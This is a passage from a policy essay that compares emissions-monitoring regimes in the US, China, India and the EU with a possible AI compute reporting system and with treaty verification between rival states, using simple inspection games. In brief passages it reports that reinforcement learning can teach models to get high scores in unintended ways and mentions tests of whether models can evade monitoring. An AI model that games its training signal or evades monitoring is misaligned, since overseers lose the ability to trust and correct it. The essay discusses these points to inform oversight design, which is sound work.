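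Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a plant that couldn't comply was better off lying. The early rules also set no schedule of penalties for reporting violations.

China has since made falsifying monitoring data riskier. The revised Environmental Protection Law, in force since January 2015, allows up to 15 days' detention for those responsible when a plant pollutes illegally by tampering with its monitoring data. Under a judicial interpretation in force since January 2017, a major polluter that falsifies automatic monitoring data while emitting pollutants such as SO2 can face criminal charges. A 2021 amendment to the Criminal Law extended the crime of issuing false certificates to staff of environmental monitoring firms.

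The satellite study can't show whether these laws worked. Its statistical model gives each plant a separate baseline for every calendar year, so the estimates depend on the change between the first and second halves of 2014, before any of the laws took effect.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat provides a cleaner test of outside auditors. A 1996 court order required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

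In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. Technical staff from engineering colleges later visited a sample of these plants without warning and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of the plants met the limit on particles in the stack gas, and 73 percent of their readings fell just below it. In the unannounced measurements, 59 percent of readings were over the limit.

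Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

For the other plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and had the engineering colleges re-check a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, they also paid more to the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance. Some firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly for the plants that weren't paying it.

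The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. They had reason to fear accurate reports because the board had cut off utilities to about 10 percent of the sample in the year before the study.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if auditors still didn't fear a re-check. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other countries or industries.

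American plants also hire and pay the crews that conduct their RATAs. This arrangement is less open to abuse than Gujarat's, because EPA can recalculate the results and officials may observe the tests. But plant staff can mislead even an honest crew by adjusting the monitor before the crew arrives, as they did at Berkshire. EPA's nearest equivalent to the re-checks is the field audit, which covers very few plants.

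### Monitors with and without a market in Surat

The same board later required continuous monitors at 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat, most of them in the textile industry. The monitors measured the total weight of particles leaving the stack. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomized experiment in which 162 of these plants joined a new emissions market and 156 stayed under the old limits, whose enforcement depended on occasional visits by inspectors and auditors. Both groups had the same kind of monitor and the same regulator.

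The researchers had tested the monitors alone in an earlier randomized trial and found that they had no effect on emissions. This was because Indian rules allowed penalties only on the basis of samples taken in person, so the board could use a monitor's readings to decide where to send inspectors, but not to punish anyone.

In the market, a plant needed one permit for each kilogram of emissions its monitors recorded. The board gave out 80 percent of the permits free and sold the rest. It charged plants 200 rupees for each kilogram they had no permit for, when permits were trading at 5 to 16 rupees, and deducted this from a deposit paid in advance. In the first period, one plant that had never paid its deposit emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456. The board closed it until it paid the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees (3,260 × 200), more than ten times what the permits would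 have cost. The plant reopened after two weeks.

Plants in the market held enough permits in 99 percent of cases, while only 66 percent of them had met the old concentration limit before the market began. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because buying a permit is easier than cleaning up a stack. The better evidence is that emissions in the market group were 20 to 30 percent lower than in the control group, which Greenstone and colleagues attribute to better compliance and a stricter target. The board had at first overestimated emissions, and it lowered the cap from 280 tons a month to 170 when permits turned out to be cheap. Some of the improvement therefore came from a tougher limit, which a regulator could also set without a market. The emissions data came from the plants' own monitors. Plants in the market had more to gain from a low reading, so any tampering would have made the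 market look better than it was.

The board also penalized missing data in the market, replacing gaps with estimates that became more punitive as a plant's share of missing data grew. Plants in the market reported more of their data than the control group throughout the experiment. The control group largely caught up later, and the average reporting rate rose to more than 85 percent, still far below the American rate. Because of the remaining gaps, the estimated effect on emissions is a range.

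When the market reopened in December 2020 after the COVID-19 lockdown, many plants were still closed and sending no data, so the board's formula for filling gaps assigned them high emissions. They petitioned, and the board gave them extra permits. Without those permits, 37 plants would have been in violation. Part 75 avoids this problem by counting only the hours in which a unit burns fuel.

Researchers who had worked with the regulators for about a decade helped design the market and sat on its oversight committee. It is unclear how well a market would run without that help. According to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, a SciDev.Net report, Gujarat is setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, and neighboring Maharashtra is developing one for SO2. Karthik Ganesan, a fellow at a New Delhi research institute, told the outlet that trading requires extensive staff training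 and investment and may take years to make an appreciable difference in India.

### The European Union

Most plants in the European Union's carbon market calculate their CO2 emissions from the fuel they burn and its carbon content, without a monitor in the stack. This is reasonable for CO2, since Quick found that fuel records were more accurate than stack monitors. A regulator can therefore get good data on some pollutants without stack monitors.

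The checking is weaker. Each year an independent verifier accredited by a national body must approve the plant's report, but the plant's operator chooses and pays the verifier, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

Results may be better in Europe, where accreditation bodies supervise the verifiers, and a verifier can compare a plant's figures with bills from fuel suppliers, who have no reason to understate their sales. A plant without enough allowances also owes €100 per missing ton, adjusted for inflation, and must still surrender the missing allowances. But Gujarat's auditors also needed certification and could lose it, so accreditation on its own is weak protection. Random re-checks like those in Gujarat would show how much European verifiers miss.

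*Essential Elements of Robust MRV-Systems* (Hoffmann, Mühlpointner et al., 2020), a study for the German Environment Agency, compared the rules of 13 trading and reporting schemes to find out when a ton in one is equal to a ton in another. It identified four main risks of linking two markets: weak implementation and enforcement, differences in accuracy, double counting, and loopholes that let emissions leave the system. *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (Dünnenberger, Astrera et al., 2026) found that governments differ in how much verification they leave to accredited firms. It recommends that regulators keep enough staff to re-check the data even where private firms do most of the work.

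### What varied and what didn't

In all these systems, the plant owns its monitor or fuel meter, so ownership can't explain why some records were better than others. The checks and the cost of missing data varied much more.

| System | Main check on the plant's figures | Who pays for it | What missing data cost the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid Rain Program | EPA software and a yearly or half-yearly RATA | EPA and the plant | More allowances |
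| RECLAIM | Yearly audit by inspectors | The district | More allowances |
| China, 2014 | Local environmental bureaus | Government | No set penalty at first |
| Surat market | State pollution board | Government | More permits |
| EU carbon market | Accredited verifier | The operator | A cautious estimate in place of the data |

The Surat experiment is the best evidence that institutions matter more than hardware, because the researchers held the hardware constant. It can't show which part of the new system caused the change, since tradable permits, a cap on the total weight of emissions and fixed fines were introduced together. But the monitors changed nothing until their readings had legal consequences, which supports the American choice to make the monitor's record the measure of compliance.

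RECLAIM shows that good rules aren't enough either. Its rules were close to those of the Acid Rain Program, but its sites were much more varied and its penalties depended on negotiation. Surat was more like the Acid Rain Program in both respects, since most of its sites were textile plants and its fines followed a formula. A regulator that monitors many kinds of site should probably expect results closer to RECLAIM's.

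Public data help only if someone uses them. Chinese plants posted their readings hourly, and local officials could have compared them with satellite data. Instead, outside researchers using a foreign satellite published the comparison four years after the limits changed. The options for checking readings also depend on the pollutant. Satellites can detect SO2, and CO2 can be checked against fuel use, but checking the particle readings in Gujarat required someone to go to the plant with a probe.

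The enforcing government's interest in accurate readings is harder to measure. EPA doesn't own the power plants it regulates, and false readings at one plant undermine the national cap the agency has to defend. A Chinese county that controlled a plant could lose money or face embarrassment if the plant's readings were accurate. In Europe, national authorities enforce a shared cap against their own industries, so a lenient authority would help firms at home while the whole market bore the cost.

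Gujarat's pollution board invited researchers to find out how bad its data were, then acted on what they found. This is unusual for a regulator, and the experiments there show what monitors can do for one that wants accurate figures. A regulator that does not could install the same monitors and give the readings no legal force, as India's rules did before the market began.

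## What a compute reporting system could copy

American and European governments collect documents from AI developers and have begun to ask data centers for electricity figures. None of the main rules requires a company to meter its compute (the chip time it uses to train and run AI models) and send the readings to a regulator, as power plants do with their emissions.

The United States came closest to a compute reporting system in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about any AI model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and about any cluster of linked chips capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never finished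 the rule. Even under the rule, companies would have worked out the figures themselves.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Developers must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission. They must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A separate EU rule requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use once a year.

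The US federal government has mostly asked AI developers for voluntary cooperation. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Trump signed an order in June 2026 inviting them to submit models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

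Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, lists California, New York and Illinois as states with safety laws for frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. California's law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so it works more like accident reporting than continuous monitoring.

Several federal proposals would add to these duties. The details in the table come from Saxena, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) and the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

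| Proposal | Who would report | What | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | Data centers of 1 megawatt or more | Energy use and site characteristics | Yearly |
| H.R. 9183 | AI data centers above 50 megawatts | Environmental impacts | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies training frontier models | Risk plans and safety incidents | Not a fixed schedule for incidents |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and other incidents | Within seven days |

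The Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed its form on November 27, 2026, but its notice doesn't settle whether filing would be mandatory. In April, EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that answering its three pilot surveys was voluntary. Warren and Senator Josh Hawley want the mandatory version to include hourly and peak figures, according to devtake's *US government is about to make data centers show their power bills*. An hourly electricity figure would be the closest equivalent yet to a power plant's record.

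Utilities can also report their customers. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that federal energy regulators have approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a registry, and that Congress passed a bill on December 1 directing EIA to add computing sites to one of its regular forms.

### Part by part

| Part of the emissions system | Counterpart at a data center | Match |
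|---|---|---|
| Unit: a boiler or turbine with its generator | A site, or a group of linked sites | Good |
| Quantity: tons of SO2 | Chip-hours or operations | Countable, but disputed |
| Meter: the monitor in the stack | Chip counters and job logs | Good, but easy to edit |
| Reference method | Electricity meters, chip sales records, repeated calculations | Partial |
| Substitute data | Full use of every chip | Good |
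| Designated representative | A named officer at the site and at each large customer | Good |
| Allowances and an automatic penalty | Extra duties above a threshold, fines for missing reports | Poor |

A data center suits this kind of regulation because it stays in one place, draws a lot of power and has an identifiable owner. Deciding how large a site must be before it has to report is harder. A hypothetical site with 10,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI computing, would draw about 14 megawatts at full load, counting servers and cooling. EIA's proposed survey would cover it, but the 50-megawatt threshold in H.R. 9183 would exempt any site with up to about 36,000 such chips. Developers can also train one model across several sites, which H.R. 9183 partly addresses by counting a connected group of facilities as one.

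Much of the equipment needed to measure compute use already exists. Accelerators record their own power use and activity, and the software that assigns jobs to chips logs which customer used each chip and when. Cloud companies need such logs to bill their customers. But the usual utilization counter on Nvidia's chips measures only the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, so a chip can show 100 percent while performing a fraction of the arithmetic it could. Chip-hours are therefore easier to audit than the number of operations performed.

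The operator controls the software, and editing a log takes less effort than biasing an analyzer before and after every test, as staff did at Berkshire. Engineers could expose later edits by having a separate device cryptographically sign each reading as it arrives, but that wouldn't help if the reading was already false.

The independent reference is harder to copy. A test crew can sample stack gas with its own instruments, but a finished computation leaves nothing in the chip to sample. An inspector could run a job with a known number of operations and check that the log records it correctly, much like checking an emissions monitor with calibration gas. But that tests the meter only during the inspection.

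To check the past, a regulator would need other traces. The utility's electricity meter is a good one, because the utility loses money if it reads low. Saved copies of a partly trained model are another, since an inspector can repeat a stretch of the training and see whether the result matches. Erben and colleagues also suggest comparing two ways of estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model:

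Hardware: chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Model: 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per token (a fragment of text the model learns from) for each parameter (a number that training adjusts). If the imaginary site's chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieve 40 percent of that, and run for 28 days, the hardware formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the model has 200 billion parameters and learned from 8 trillion tokens, the model formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁴. But the developer supplied both sets of figures, so the agreement between the results proves no more than the arithmetic checks in ECMPS do.

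A regulator could copy the designated representative almost unchanged. The survey that Texas sent to data center developers in 2026 ends with an attestation that the answers are accurate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). A power plant's representative can answer for everything the plant burns, but a data center's operator may know only how many chips ran, not what customers did with them. Customers who rent a large share of a site would therefore have to sign for their own use.

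Of the Acid Rain Program's features, its automatic consequences fit compute reporting least well. Each ton of SO2 uses up an allowance, but a chip-hour has no similar consequence unless a government caps or taxes compute. Under H.R. 9183, EPA would first have to seek corrective action from an operator that failed to report, and could impose a penalty only if the report was still missing six months after it was due. The bill sets no dollar amount for the penalty.

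Texas shows how much consequences matter for reporting. Developers there had failed to answer earlier state surveys about water use. In 2026 the governor paused approvals for large data centers until the state finished an audit, and 95 percent of projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The pause probably explains most of the difference. Similarly, monitors in Surat achieved little until their readings had legal force.

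A threshold like the EU's can attach a consequence to reported compute without a market, but it changes who has a reason to cheat. In an allowance market, hiding a ton is worth the same to every owner. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the developer of the model above is only 4 percent below the threshold, and a small undercount could determine whether it has to notify anyone. A developer at 10²⁶ would have to hide nine-tenths of its operations to avoid notifying. The regulator could therefore concentrate its audits on models declared just below the threshold. Those audits would need to be more accurate than a RATA requires, since a 10 percent error could make a model above the threshold appear to be below it.

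### Two days without records

Suppose the logging system at the imaginary site fails for 48 hours. Under the simplest default, the regulator assumes that every chip ran the whole time:

10,000 chips × 48 hours = 480,000 chip-hours

If the chips were busy 60 percent of the time, they used 288,000 chip-hours, and the site's reported total is 192,000 too high. That overstatement is mild compared with the worst case for the hypothetical coal unit, which had to report five times what it emitted. A chip can't be more than fully busy, so the regulator could apply the maximum from the first missing hour without copying the graduated steps in the emissions rules.

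The operator might still want to show that the site was quieter. Part 75 lets the owner of a scrubber use its operating data for a similar purpose, and a data center could use its electricity bill. If the site draws 4 megawatts with its chips idle and 14 with all of them busy, and the utility's meter shows an average of 10, then:

(10 − 4) / (14 − 4) = 60 percent

That brings the charge back to 288,000 chip-hours. Power doesn't rise exactly in line with use, so a cautious regulator would round the figure up.

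The default of assuming full use of every chip when records are missing is also weak because it is mild. For a site that is usually 95 percent busy, it would overstate use by only about 5 percent, so an operator with something to hide would face almost no penalty for losing the records. The default also can't show what the chips were doing during the gap. That problem doesn't arise for SO2, because the program needs only total emissions.

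The regulator could add a second default and assume that all the missing hours went into training the developer's largest current model. Congress took a similar approach when it told EPA to treat an unmonitored unit as uncontrolled. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, 480,000 chip-hours come to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 17 percent of the EU threshold. This wouldn't affect most developers, but one that had already declared 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations from other hours would cross the threshold and have to notify the Commission. Without a threshold or some other charge, neither default would penalize the operator, just as missing SO2 data cost almost nothing in allowances at 2025 prices.

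### What to count

EPA could build a market in SO2 allowances because chemists already knew how to measure SO2 and a ton from one stack is the same substance as a ton from another. But a chip-hour spent training a model that can break into computer networks looks the same in a log as one spent recommending videos. Governments care about compute mainly as an indicator of what AI systems can do, and it is becoming less reliable for that purpose.

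Erben and colleagues explain that developers used to get most of their gains from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They now get more from later training, from letting models reason for longer when answering, and from training data that other models generate. Better algorithms also get more out of the same number of operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Most of those models would therefore fall below the threshold used in Biden's order and in a 2025 Senate bill that would require government testing of advanced models, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

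In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should agree on limits based partly on a different quantity, perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the test text, and perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower values mean better predictions. On a test set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

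Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

On December 4, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. IT之家 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models. The index in the table is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

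| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to get high scores in unintended ways.

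Pachocki had conceded the gap, along with several other weaknesses. He acknowledged that developers test on different text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's AI chief made the same point, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki also acknowledged that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so progress will appear to slow as models approach it, even if each small gain matters more. A regulator could fix the first problem with a secret common test set, a rough counterpart to calibration gas, though a developer could still adjust a model to do worse on it.

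Compute reflects reinforcement learning better than loss does, because that training uses chip-hours. Loss better reflects gains in efficiency. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. But thezvi also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, so perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

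Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability benchmarks taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already published figures on how it divides its compute and said it planned to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That access would allow a much fuller check than EPA's few field audits, but a person has to do the checking, so it is not telemetry.

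The case for compute reporting doesn't require compute to measure danger precisely. Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold only to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and reviewing the threshold regularly. They argue that compute is still the best measure available before a model is released, partly because outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. A regulator could also collect raw chip-hours and electricity use and change the formula later, much as EPA uses the same flow reading to calculate SO2, CO2 and heat input. I find this argument convincing for a reporting duty but much less so for a hard limit, where an error in the formula would stop the wrong model.

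### Chips outside the declared sites

EPA rarely has to look for large power plants, because they connect to the grid and sell electricity. Data centers are harder to list. Aldern reports in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* that Harvard-led researchers used locations and building footprints to identify 403 very large ones in the United States, and estimated that they use about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The researchers could include only sites they had verified. The sites they found in Virginia account for about 15 percent of the state's electricity sales, while the state's main utility estimates that data centers buy 28 percent of the power it sells. The percentages have different bases, but the gap suggests that outsiders miss a lot.

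With a registry that utilities fill in, a regulator would find most large sites without relying on their owners, but could miss data centers with their own off-grid plants and smaller groups of chips in ordinary buildings. To find the smaller groups, the regulator would need sellers to report each accelerator's serial number and buyer, and would then compare the total with what sites declare. If the imaginary site declared 10,000 chips but sellers had delivered 12,000 to its owner, the owner would have to account for the other 2,000.

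Resale weakens that check, and once chips cross a border, enforcement depends on another government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

The size of large training runs gives the regulator some protection against hidden accelerators. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 hidden accelerators would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 10,000 would need about 29 days. A developer competing at the frontier can't easily wait 290 days. This protection shrinks as chips get faster and training gets more efficient.

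### Secrecy and cost

Anyone can look up a power plant's hourly emissions, but AI companies keep much less detailed figures private. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, asked the developers of more than 400 data center projects for permission to publish their answers, but only six projects had agreed by December 3. Part of the reluctance was about revealing exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county. EIA plans to publish its survey results only as totals. The agency's last attempt to survey a similar industry, cryptocurrency mining, stopped in 2024 after two companies sued and called the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters reporter Kearney.

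Hourly chip-use data is commercially valuable because a rival could use it to work out when a developer had started a large training run and roughly how big it was. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

A regulator could keep the hourly record confidential and publish totals a year later, but it would lose the kind of checking by outside researchers that exposed the mismatch between China's monitors and the satellite data. It would need more inspectors of its own to make up for that loss.

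Supporters of disclosure can point to the energy industry's long history of reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026), an advocacy group's case for data center transparency, notes that Congress created the predecessor of the Energy Information Administration in 1976, when the country faced energy shortages. Companies may also benefit when their rivals have to keep records. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI suspended training of its most advanced models in September 2026 to work on safety, that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that such decisions are hard to make without knowing whether other developers apply similar standards.

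Cost is a weaker objection. EIA estimates that its yearly form would take 1,400 data centers 12,200 hours in total and cost them about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 each. Continuous reporting would cost much more, but even the $111,000 a year that a coal unit spends on its monitors would be less than 0.04 percent of the price of the imaginary site's chips, assuming $30,000 each. The companies' engineers would have to secure the reporting link, since it could give attackers a way in.

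The government's share of the cost would probably be larger than EPA's $4 million a year. EPA can hire people who know how to test a gas analyzer, and the test is much the same at every plant. An inspector who repeats part of a training run needs scarce skills and access to both expensive chips and the developer's code, and would have to start again with the next developer's system.

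## Why the model weakens between rival states

A government that wants to repeat part of a training run can order a domestic developer to hand over the code, but it can't order a developer in another country, or that country's army, to do the same. Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to limit the compute they spend on training AI models, and each has its large data centers send the other an hourly record of chip use. Engineers could copy most of Part 75's technical rules into such a treaty. But American plant owners followed those rules because EPA and the courts enforced them, and no such body has authority over A and B.

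### Taking the regulator away

EPA decides whether a monitor is good enough and which reference method to use when its accuracy is disputed. Rival states A and B would have to accept each other's certificates or agree on a joint laboratory. If A's monitors read 5 percent below B's test instruments, nobody would have the authority to decide which are wrong.

EPA can also send inspectors to any plant in the program. B's inspectors would need visas, a flight and A's permission, and A could block any of these when an inspection was needed.

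When a plant's monitor fails, EPA counts substitute tons for the missing data and deducts allowances from an account the agency runs. If a data center in state A stops reporting for two days, state B can enter 480,000 chip-hours in its own copy of the ledger, but state A can ignore the entry.

Criminal law is also unavailable between rival states. American prosecutors could charge the employees who tampered with the monitors at Berkshire, but B can't prosecute a technician in A. If A's government ordered the tampering, A's prosecutors won't either.

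The host state, the country where the data center is located, may therefore be cheating or protecting a company that is. Chinese counties that had to police plants they controlled faced a milder version of this problem.

Between rival states, a sensor that the operator owns is weaker evidence, even if nobody has tampered with it. EPA can put some trust in an owner's monitor because an owner who falsifies its data risks prosecution and because employees sometimes report fraud. An employee in state A who reported cheating to state B would be treated as a spy. If A would send B a clean record whether or not it was complying, the record gives B no evidence of compliance.

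Rival states would also find it harder to publish the hourly figures. An hourly record from a military data center could show an enemy when the army was preparing an operation and which buildings to bomb. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a game-theory paper on pausing AI development, cites research by Coe and Vaynman arguing that arms control is rare because the openness needed to reassure a rival can itself threaten security.

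Weak checking is normal in international law. *Measurement, Reporting and Verification in a Post-2012 Climate Agreement* (Breidenich and Bodansky, 2009) finds that virtually every environmental treaty requires governments to report something, but that most have no procedure for verifying the reports. Even the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals and is generally regarded as a success, has no regular verification procedure. It also lets governments combine their companies' figures before reporting them, to protect business secrets.

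The treaty on pollution from ships is a rare exception. It requires oil tankers to carry equipment that measures the oil in their discharges and to keep a record book that inspectors in foreign ports can read. This is quite close to a smokestack monitor, but inspection depends on the tanker sailing into the inspector's jurisdiction, which a data center never does.

### An inspection game

A simple game shows how much deterrence is lost between rival states. In the domestic case, a company gets a payoff of 3 if it complies and 5 if it cheats undetected. If the regulator catches it, it loses the extra 2 and pays a fine, F. By Sigman's rule for the allowance market, the company does better by complying if d, the chance of getting caught, is above 2 / (2 + F). With a fine of 18, any chance above 10 percent is enough. If inspectors can't achieve that, the legislature can raise the fine.

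Now put A and B in the company's place. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B catches A racing in secret, no court can collect a fine, so B races too and both end up with 1. If d is the chance of detection, A's average payoff from cheating is d × 1 + (1 − d) × 5, which falls below the 3 it gets from complying only if d is above 50 percent. The treaty therefore needs a detection rate five times as high, and no legislature can lower that requirement. B can add trade sanctions, but those usually hurt B too, while EPA loses nothing by collecting a fine.

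B also has to be fairly sure that A is cheating before it acts. Let q be the probability B assigns to A cheating. B gets 3 × (1 − q) on average if it stays in the agreement and 1 if it leaves, so it leaves only when q is above two-thirds. A can therefore cheat without B leaving as long as q stays below that level.

A can use missing data to cheat while leaving B only suspicious. Suppose B starts with a 5 percent suspicion, and a cheating A would always black out the records of the site it was using. If honest breakdowns cause a similar gap 30 percent of the time, the gap raises B's suspicion only to 15 percent, and B does nothing. If they cause one only 1 percent of the time, the gap raises it to 84 percent, and B leaves. Reliable monitors are therefore worth even more between rivals than at home, because a gap in the records is stronger evidence of cheating when honest breakdowns are rare.

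The treaty could put a charge c on gaps, as Part 75 does. EPA takes the allowances itself, but A would have to hand over the payment, and it will do so only if refusing would leave it worse off. An honest A that had a breakdown gets 3 − c if it pays and 1 if the agreement collapses, so it won't pay more than 2. An A that used the gap to cheat has already gained 2, so a charge below 2 doesn't deter it. With these payoffs, no charge both deters cheating and keeps an honest country in the agreement. If keeping to the limit were worth 4 to each side, any charge between 1 and 3 would do both.

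Even then, B has to be willing to leave over an unpaid charge. If A has a gap in its data and refuses to pay, B may still think A is probably honest, in which case it would rather stay. B will leave only if it sees the refusal as a sign of guilt, which happens only where honest countries are known to pay. So a charge for missing data works if both sides already treat it as binding, but the payoffs won't make them start doing so.

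Gan's model is much fuller and reaches a related condition, that two countries can sustain a pause in AI development if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind the other and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen frontier at the beginning of the pause. But both countries' stocks of computing hardware keep growing, so two years later it would need only 5.74 months. As the leader's time to react shrinks, deterrence takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the agreement is no longer worth its cost. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

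The numbers describe a scenario and aren't forecasts, but they are discouraging for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year US-Chinese pause. Deterrence is also harder between closer rivals. If the trailing country had as much compute as the leader, it would initially need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Some researchers reject the premise that a country is tempted to cheat when its rival keeps its word. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In the game above, that means lowering the cheater's payoff from 5 to, say, 2. Each country then holds back if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so, or 33 percent if mutual restraint is worth 4. On this view, verification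 mainly has to raise each side's confidence in the other to that threshold, after which trust can build on itself. Whether 5 or 2 is more accurate depends on what leaders believe about winning, which outsiders can't measure.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, conclude that an agreement based only on verification would become unstable and dangerous if the main states thought a sudden, decisive breakout plausible. They add that near-real-time checks would leave a cheater perhaps a few hours to finish. The quarterly filing that suits EPA would be far too slow to catch such a breakout.

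### The United States and Canada

The closest international counterpart to the Acid Rain Program is the Air Quality Agreement, which the United States and Canada signed on March 13, 1991, four months after Congress created the program. The Government of Canada's *Transboundary air* reproduces the text. The agreement required the United States to have continuous monitors on its larger power plants by January 1, 1995. It required Canada to estimate its plants' emissions with "a method of comparable effectiveness" and to install continuous monitors where appropriate.

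The agreement has almost none of the verification and enforcement rules that support Part 75. Neither country may send inspectors into the other's plants, and there is no penalty for missing data or excess emissions. A committee with equal numbers from each country exchanges emissions information and publishes a progress report every two years. A country with a complaint can demand consultations within 30 days and then negotiations within 90. After that, the two governments only have to consider referring the dispute to the International Joint Commission, which handles their shared waters, or else agree on another way to settle it. All obligations depend on available funds, and either country can leave on a year's notice.

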